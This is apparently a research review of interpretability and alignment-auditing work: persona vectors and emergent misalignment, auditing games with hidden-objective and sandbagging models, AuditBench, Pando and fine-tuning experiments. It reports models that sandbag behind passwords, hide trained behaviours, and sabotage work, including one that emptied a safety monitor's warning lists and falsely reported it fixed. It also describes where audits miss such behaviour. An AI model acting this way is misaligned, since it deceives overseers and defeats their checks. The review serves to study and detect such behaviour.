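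A persona vector probably combines several features that an autoencoder would separate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a persona vector for evil with the latents of a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. The vector's closest matches included latents for violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures, but none had a cosine similarity as high as 0.4. A persona vector is easier to compute than a dictionary, but the researcher has to name the trait in advance and be able to elicit it by prompting, so this method would not have found a feature nobody expected, such as the one for paper-clip nonsense.

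### Is the fine-tuned model playing a villain?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They fine-tuned four open models on insecure code and tested them on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far its activation in the original model lay from the average activation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned models' answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

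The correlations behind the second average varied widely. The correlation for the evil prompt was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as for the fine-tuned Olmo model, and +0.69 in Gemma. The result is still good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely switches the model to a villain who behaves the same way everywhere. It fits a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning makes a villain latent easier to activate and prompts that resemble the training data activate it most. Dubiński and colleagues' models, which misbehaved mainly when a prompt contained cues from training, would fit that version too.

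### What only a closed model's developer could establish

OpenAI found the persona features by training an autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Outside researchers cannot check the finding in GPT-4o itself, but they can test whether similar features play a role in emergent misalignment in open-weight models.

OpenAI claims that a toxic persona latent in GPT-4o can make the model misaligned, but outsiders cannot check this because they have no access to its weights or activations. A similar latent in Llama makes OpenAI's account more believable, but the Llama latent would exist even if OpenAI had mislabelled its own latent or made a mistake in steering.

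The broader claim is that narrow harmful training strengthens villain-like representations a model already has. Outsiders can test this, and Arditi and Chen had found much of the evidence for it before OpenAI's paper appeared. An Anthropic programme supported them, but they studied models that anyone could download.

Open weights have also let researchers test causation during fine-tuning, as well as by steering finished models. Nadaf removed the persona directions he had found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from its activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of judged replies that were misaligned fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The procedure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may work partly by preventing the model from learning what the fine-tuning data teaches.

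OpenAI had advantages that the open studies of 2025 lacked, most obviously scale. Arditi and Chen's models had only 7 and 8 billion weights. Vetter and colleagues later reached 27 billion, and their largest model had the strongest villain latent. That model also had a different autoencoder from the others, so either its size or the autoencoder could explain the result.

The open studies also lacked the models' original pre-training data. Arditi and Chen used a public text collection, and Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents as a stand-in for the undisclosed data. The documents that most strongly activated the misalignment latents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and mocking opinion pieces. This suggests but doesn't show that the models learned the latents from such pages.

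Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of those documents did not produce coherent misalignment either. Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.4% after fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The villainous content therefore contributed to misalignment, but only when it had a chat format or a language model's phrasing.

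OLMo-3 is better suited to studying where persona features come from, because its developers published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. OpenAI published no comparable checkpoints for GPT-4o. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract an evil vector from OLMo-3 after 0.22% of pre-training, and early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final vector, so the direction continued to change as training went on.

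The open studies also lacked anything like OpenAI's helpful-only models. Open base models are a poor substitute because, although they have had no safety training, they have not learned to be assistants either. OLMo-3's training recipe is public, so a group with enough computing power could repeat it without the refusal examples.

The 2025 persona searches used only supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini through reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, partly filled this gap in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were trying to reproduce an Anthropic result without Claude's weights or the details of its training. They trained OLMo-3 models and OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, with reinforcement learning in coding environments where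 the models could cheat.

When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. One OLMo-3 7B model learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead. It framed a colleague in 65% of one set of tests but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the insecure-code study. Golechha and colleagues measured behaviour and chains of thought, not persona latents. They released the checkpoints, so other researchers can look for the latents without a developer's permission.

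## Blind audits with and without internal access, March 2025 to April 2026

The researchers who searched for persona latents already knew how their models misbehaved, but the investigators in an auditing game do not. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and the investigators have a limited time to find it. Researchers can also give investigators different tools to measure how much access to a model's internals adds to talking to it.

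### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game built around a model with a concealed objective. They had trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters, and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model that overrated long answers, for instance, would teach a chatbot to pad its replies. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* (2025) reports that four teams of people investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

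A game with four teams and one model is too small to rank auditing tools, and players can't repeat it once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that combines chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and reports that it can uncover a model's hidden goal. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to form a guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed it. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

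The original model was closed, so Anthropic also released a copy built on Llama 3.3 70B. The copy's training began with invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that the copy withstands black-box red-teaming, which makes it hard to audit with standard techniques.

### The sandbagging game

A model that *sandbags*, or performs below its real ability on a test, could hide a dangerous skill from the people deciding whether to release it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors would notice by having a red team prepare five models and a blue team judge which of them were sandbagging.

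Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens, and Oak's was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in its list of available tools. Without its password, Cedar imitated Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like the genuine errors of a weak model. The other three models were benign, but two had odd habits that the red team hoped would cause false alarms.

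In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply linear probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks and overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
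| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign: the small Llama, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about only one model in phase one, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's. The high probabilities of sandbagging that the team gave the benign models are probably exaggerated, because a team could win only by giving each sandbagger at least 90%.

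The blue team used its internal access to build deception probes similar to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes correctly gave high scores across many tasks to Cedar, the model that was hardest to catch. However, they also fired on the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they wrongly gave Maple high scores, an error that a larger set of ordinary chats for comparison would have prevented. The team could not tell at the time which scores were correct, so it relied mostly on prompting.

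Fine-tuning worked best. In phase two, the blue team trained most of the models, each time on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much scores on that kind of task improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the same test helped clear Maple. The team ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The method also produced false alarms, since Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. It requires fine-tuning access but not access to activations, so an outsider could use it on a closed model if the developer offered fine-tuning.

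Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case in which black-box access was insufficient. That is fair for these models, but the rules favoured the probes by letting the red team train its models to defeat black-box monitoring but not white-box detectors. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team used only black-box methods, caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The two games together involved ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

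### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing its models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to avoid detection. They added two benign models and ran all five through Petri, a program in which one language model holds long test conversations with another.

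A human auditor then had two hours to review the reports and transcripts and correctly identified all five models. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. For the other two, the summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but the program lost that evidence when it averaged scores over about 2,100 conversations. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Transcripts were therefore enough for this audit. Its weak point was how the program summarised them overall, and access to activations would not have fixed that. The audit would have been easier if the benign models had behaved as well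 as Anthropic's released models do. A model that hid its sabotage or recognised a test would be much harder to catch this way.

### Prefilled replies and secret knowledge

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared black-box and white-box tools on the same models. They trained three kinds of model to use knowledge that they deny having. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word without saying it. The second kind follows instructions encoded in its prompt and refuses to reveal them. The User Gender models answer as though the user were a woman or a man but deny knowing the user's gender.

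A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. The most effective tool was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the audited model's reply and the model continues it. If the reply begins "My secret is:", the most likely continuation is often the secret. A related method, *user persona sampling*, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because training to keep a secret may affect only the assistant's turns. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. They did much worse on Taboo, where every tool was largely ineffective when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

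The white-box tools, mainly the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped in most settings but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may hold no trace of it. The tools did better on ordinary requests that the model needed the secret to answer. The same readings from the original models, which had not been trained to keep a secret, gave the auditor almost no help, so the useful signal came from that training.

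The white-box tools looked better in an earlier draft, for which the researchers had trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on data related to their secrets. This biased the activations towards those secrets and made the tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data to guard against the readable traces that others had found in narrowly fine-tuned models.

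"Black-box" access here includes more than chatting with the model. Prefilling and user persona sampling require control over the raw text the model receives, which many commercial services do not offer.

The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a User Gender model without that hint. They gave 1,000 real user prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original, then looked for systematic differences between the replies in two ways. First, they had a language model compare the replies directly. Second, they ran the replies through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and checked which latents were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Both methods use only the audited models' replies, so comparing them does not test whether access to those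 models' internals helps.

Neither method found the assumption about gender. The fine-tuned model never expressed it in response to those prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to. Kempf and colleagues say that access to internals could plausibly have revealed it. That may be right, but Cywiński and colleagues had extracted the same kind of secret by prefilling the model's reply once the auditor knew that the secret concerned gender. In the output comparison, nothing had suggested asking about gender.

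Both methods found harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The language-model method also revealed that the Qwen model's average reply had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

### The 56 models of AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to compare tools on a larger and more varied set of models. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, appear only in certain contexts.

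In *transcript distillation*, the researchers trained the model for each behaviour on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows that behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 generated documents that describe testers observing the behaviour in a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. When a system prompt tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.

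At this stage, many models stated their hidden behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained ones on about 51%. They therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and had a language model rewrite the replies to remove the admissions. One version of the training against confession used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies. The other used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also took the original confessions as examples to avoid. After KTO, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

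The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens and then had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched, a generous standard. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it prefilling, user persona sampling or *text completion*, in which the model continues raw text without any chat format, made no difference. Success rose only when the researchers added *scaffolding*, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the technique, runs them all and returns the results together. With scaffolding, text completion reached 58.0%, user persona sampling 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%, making them the three best tools overall.

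The five white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the tools' average effect with the success rate of scaffolded text completion.

| Behaviour instilled by | Trained against confession by | Change from plain chat with white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
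|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point | About 31%, averaged over both transcript rows |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points | (as above) |

The 31% figure is calculated from the others, since each row covers a quarter of the runs and the overall rate is 58.0%. The best prompting tool's lead therefore comes almost entirely from document-trained models. These models learned from plain text, so prompting them with plain text tends to reproduce their training text. On the hardest models, those trained on transcripts and then with KTO, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and none, with or without internal access, beat it by more than 2.1 points.

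The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained against confession with supervised fine-tuning. That may partly explain why the white-box tools did worse on KTO models, although the scaffolded tools were adjusted the same way and kept most of their advantage on document-trained models.

### Activation oracles

Reading a list of latents or tokens takes some skill. An *activation oracle* is meant to make this easier by answering questions in ordinary language. It is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input, along with a question about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Taboo model whose secret word is "tree". The oracle identifies both the game and the word from the model's activations, although the model never says the word.

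The oracle's training combines question-and-answer conversations about activations, classification tasks, and an exercise in which it predicts the text before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. That exercise needs no human labels, but it makes the results harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. An auditor who already has the transcript could answer from it without access to activations.

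In AuditBench, the oracle described activations from 50 general prompts, answering the same question five times at each token. The oracle and a form of steering that imitates the effect of prefilling were the two strongest white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

### The model that opposed AI regulation

Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one model for which sparse autoencoders made a clear difference. The model expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The researchers had trained it on documents and then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it not to confess, which was the easiest combination to audit.

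With plain chat, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, because it rarely raised the subject of AI policy. The autoencoder tool ran the model on the same 50 general prompts, kept the most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The remaining latents included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy, compared its views on regulation in other fields, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

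If the tool had no effect, a split at least this uneven in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to adjust their tools. Success also didn't require access to internals. Fifteen runs succeeded with scaffolded prefilling, 15 with scaffolded text completion and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder helped by suggesting a topic, but asking the model to continue many varied openings did so more reliably.

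None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. When the agent used scaffolded user persona sampling, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, presumably because their training data had included such users. The agent then compared how the models treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

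### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed this check did not help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Part of the gap comes from agents underusing their tools. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it applies these tools for the agent.

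Tools can also distract the agent. The researchers steered models with an "honesty" direction, the difference between activations for honest and deceptive replies. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with plain chat. Black-box evidence also distracted the agent. With summaries of Petri conversations, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it spent less time on its own questions and detected strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

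An agent can have good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handles only the test cases. The autoencoder tool returned latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were very close to the answer. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The check without the agent was easier because the judge already knew the behaviour and only had to recognise it.

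The human blue team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem, since its probes flagged Cedar but the team did not act on them. AuditBench's low scores for white-box tools therefore reflect how well a small 2025 model could use the tools, as well as what the activations contain. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

The models are also a limitation, because each has a single behaviour that the researchers trained in directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), which tests two further tools on AuditBench, reports that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in the dominant direction of the weight change. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be less concentrated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in such games carries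 over to behaviours that nobody implanted.

### Pando and the quality of a model's explanations

A tool may help an auditor only because the auditor hadn't asked the model good enough questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To control for it, they varied how truthfully a model explains its own decisions.

Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a planted rule. Each input has ten named fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, for example, a model might say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields.

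An auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 used these to write down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new inputs. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten examples, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence,

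gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that W reveals about Y beyond what the other three already reveal. If that amount is 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent. Each figure has a margin of about two points.

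| What the auditor received besides the examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. When they gave no explanation or a false one, two white-box tools, gradients and relevance patching, helped. Gradients measure how strongly the decision responds to a slight change in each field's representation, and relevance patching is a refined way to estimate each field's contribution. The logit lens and the autoencoder made almost no difference in any of the three conditions.

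To explain this, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined each tool's scores for the fields in one scenario. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it added only about 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading, while relevance patching showed what it was using to decide, which is also how a linear probe differs from an intervention.

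A simple black-box program, which used no internals or explanations, did about as well as gradients and came close to relevance patching when explanations were false. It assumed the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. GPT-5.1 had evidently not extracted everything from the examples, so part of the gain from white-box tools could have come from better reasoning about the same data. However, an auditor would rarely know the form of a hidden rule in advance, and relevance patching doesn't require that knowledge.

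Relevance patching had the largest advantage when evidence was scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave false explanations or none. For rules that used four fields, every method scored close to 60%, although relevance patching was still much better at identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve the auditor. In about 25 hours, it tried 78 variants, including some that used autoencoder features and attention weights. The best scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching.

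## Re-tests of the misalignment direction across training methods and model families, 2026

Auditing would be much easier if misalignment looked the same inside every model. The Qwen results of June 2025 gave some reason to hope for this, since removing one direction suppressed misbehaviour in several fine-tunes. But those fine-tunes came from the same parent model, and the direction came from a LoRA adapter. In July 2026, Drake and Eberstadt, two researchers at Oxford, reported experiments that varied the training method, rank, data and model size within the Qwen2.5 family, while other groups tested other families.

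### LoRA against full fine-tuning on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the original 6,000 insecure-code examples in two ways. Some runs trained rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers, and others updated every weight. Both kinds used the same examples and the same plain text format for 750 steps. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of the eight standard questions and counted the misaligned ones as a share of all replies. For the instruct (chat-trained) version, pooled over four training seeds, the results were

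LoRA: 109 of 3,200 = 3.41%

full fine-tuning: 11 of 3,200 = 0.34%

The controls, trained on secure code, scored 0.09% with LoRA and 0.19% with full fine-tuning, so only the LoRA models clearly differed from them. The base version showed the same pattern, with 1.84% for LoRA and 0.06% for full fine-tuning. The pooled LoRA figure combines four seeds that varied widely. Three scored between 2.9% and 5.5%, and the fourth scored 0.1%.

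The fully fine-tuned models mostly answered in code, which gave them little chance to say anything malicious, but their prose replies were also misaligned less often than LoRA's. In one run, 702 of the 800 replies were code. Of the 87 coherent prose replies, one was misaligned (1.1%), compared with 6.1% for the matching LoRA model. Halving the learning rate produced many more prose replies, and 7 of 429 were misaligned (1.6%). That run had 7 misaligned replies out of 800 in total and its secure-code control had 1, so full fine-tuning may have a small effect, though still well below LoRA's.

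The two methods also used different software, hardware and learning rates. To check whether these differences mattered, Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter with the same script and learning rate as the full fine-tune. The adapter-trained model gave misaligned replies 3.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for the full fine-tune.

### The rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt trained four adapters of different sizes, with one seed each, and found that larger adapters produced less misalignment. This would be expected if full fine-tuning prevents misalignment because it can change more of the model.

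| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all replies | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

However, a larger adapter also learns faster at a given learning rate, so the table could reflect how far each adapter had trained. The researchers therefore repeated the training for the smallest and largest ranks at a lower and a higher learning rate. The figures below are shares of all replies, with shares of coherent prose in brackets.

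| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 5.1% (8.1%) |
| 0.00001 | 10.4% (15.8%) | 1.3% (3.1%) |
| 0.00003 | 3.8% (19.6%) | 0.6% (1.7%) |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and wrote no code, which contradicted the researchers' prediction that rank 1 would always be worse. They now attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together. This explanation fits the rank-64 results, where misalignment fell on both measures with more training. It fits the rank-1 results less well. At the highest learning rate, the rank-1 model's overall misalignment rate fell only because it answered in code more often, and its prose became slightly more misaligned.

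Full fine-tuning doesn't seem to be just the far end of this scale either. It finished with a higher training loss than LoRA, so a closer fit to the data does not explain why it avoided misalignment.

The stepwise pattern across ranks disappeared in smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank, though each rank was tested with only one learning rate and one seed. Small models can become misaligned, as those trained on bad advice had shown, but training on insecure code seems to be a weak way to cause it.

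Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found much the same with rank-32 adapters on 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion weights, were reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code. Three others were more misaligned with one of two seeds. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

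Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, when its misalignment was not yet significantly above the control's. The average across the seven runs that became misaligned was also 93%. Some misalignment could have been present earlier without reaching significance, but the order of events counts against any theory that a model becomes malicious in order to learn the coding task.

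### Bad medical advice

Full fine-tuning gave no such protection against openly harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison using the bad medical advice from the 2025 model organisms. The table shows the share of misaligned replies for one seed.

| Training data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full, base | Full, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
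| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

More openly harmful training data did not always make the model more misaligned. Among the three kinds of advice tested, the most explicitly harmful dataset produced the least misalignment. The researchers had the training answers rated for explicit harm without reference to any fine-tuned model. Medical advice scored 48 and led to a misalignment rate of 21.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 53 and 13.9% for financial advice and 66 and 6.4% for extreme-sports advice. Insecure code had both the lowest harm score, 38, and the lowest misalignment rate, 0.1%.

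### Movement along the direction

These comparisons required only choosing a training method and counting replies. Drake and Eberstadt examined the models' activations to find out whether LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different rates by shifting those activations in different ways.

They first computed a misalignment direction as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned replies, using models that LoRA had misaligned. Then they ran a fixed set of texts through each fine-tuned model and its parent and subtracted the averages. The result is the model's *drift*, the overall shift that fine-tuning caused. The length of the drift's projection onto the direction shows how far the model moved towards misalignment, and dividing by the drift's total length gives the cosine between the two:

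rank-1 LoRA: 15.1 / 88 ≈ +0.17

full fine-tuning: −16.1 / 154 ≈ −0.10

The two projections are about equal in size and opposite in sign, but full fine-tuning moved the activations 1.75 times as far, so a smaller share of its movement was along the direction. Both cosines are much larger in size than the roughly 0.014 typical of random directions, but they are still small. The square of 0.17 is about 0.03, so roughly 97% of the rank-1 drift, in squared length, was perpendicular to this direction.

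Much of the rest of the change was a shift back towards the base model. In the instruct models, the change had a cosine between −0.75 and −0.80 with the direction from Qwen's base version to its instruct version, whether they had trained on secure or insecure code and whichever training method was used. This is probably due in good part to the training format, which omitted the usual chat markers. The shift counts against the theory that these models became malicious simply by losing their post-training, because the fully fine-tuned models lost as much of it as any and stayed well behaved.

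The negative sign for full fine-tuning is less certain. The fixed texts were the same answers the researchers had used to compute the direction. When they switched to 200 answers the original instruct model had given to other questions, every cosine for that model became negative.

| Instruct model trained on insecure code | Original texts | Independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
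| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

Full fine-tuning has the lowest value in both columns, and Drake and Eberstadt now base their claim on the order of the values instead of their signs. On the second set of texts, LoRA did not clearly move the instruct model towards misalignment. The signs did hold in the base model, at +0.12 for LoRA and −0.18 for full fine-tuning. Insecure code had little to do with the movement away from the direction, because full fine-tuning on secure code caused nearly as much.

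The weights give some separate support. In the instruct model, LoRA updates from insecure code had 3.7 times as much output along the direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for updates from secure code. With full fine-tuning, the figure was about 1.4 times for both kinds of code.

### Transplanting and ablating the direction

Drift shows only a correlation, so Drake and Eberstadt also intervened. Soligo's team had steered the instruct model that its fine-tunes came from. Drake and Eberstadt ran a harder test by taking the direction from a LoRA fine-tune of the instruct model and adding it to the base model, which had received neither chat training nor the harmful fine-tuning. They also did the reverse, adding a direction from a fine-tuned base model to an instruct model trained on secure code.

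These transplants had a modest effect, producing an average of 2.83% misaligned replies over three seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The misaligned replies were spread over all eight questions. A fourth seed was left out because its LoRA model had given only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to average. On 20 questions not used to compute the direction, the base model's rate was 6.3% with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no steering.

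The direction also failed in the original instruct model, where adding it produced no misaligned answers in 800. At the same strength, the evil persona vector that the researchers had built from that model produced 11.5% misaligned answers. The raw cosine between the two directions was between 0.35 and 0.55, but activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions resemble each other. After *whitening*, a rescaling that evens out this variation, the cosine fell to between 0.07 and 0.17. So two different directions can each cause misalignment in some of the Qwen models they are added to.

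To test ablation, the researchers needed a model with plenty of misalignment to remove, so they used the one fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction in a few layers cut its misaligned replies from about 21% to 10%, with little change in coherence. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Removing the model's own direction in every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the replies less coherent.

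Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model left it as misaligned as before, and so did removing the persona vector, which means neither could replace the medical model's own direction. This considerably narrows the 2025 finding. The researchers also compared the directions for all four kinds of training data after whitening. Code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. By contrast, different seeds of the same insecure-code training had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that there is a partly shared set of directions, and that each dataset mostly uses its own.

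### Steering away during training

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether pushing a model away from the misalignment direction during training would prevent misalignment. They subtracted the direction from the activations throughout full fine-tuning on the bad medical advice, then removed the steering and tested the model. The table shows the average share of misaligned replies over three seeds.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered away from the direction | Steered along a random direction |
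|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

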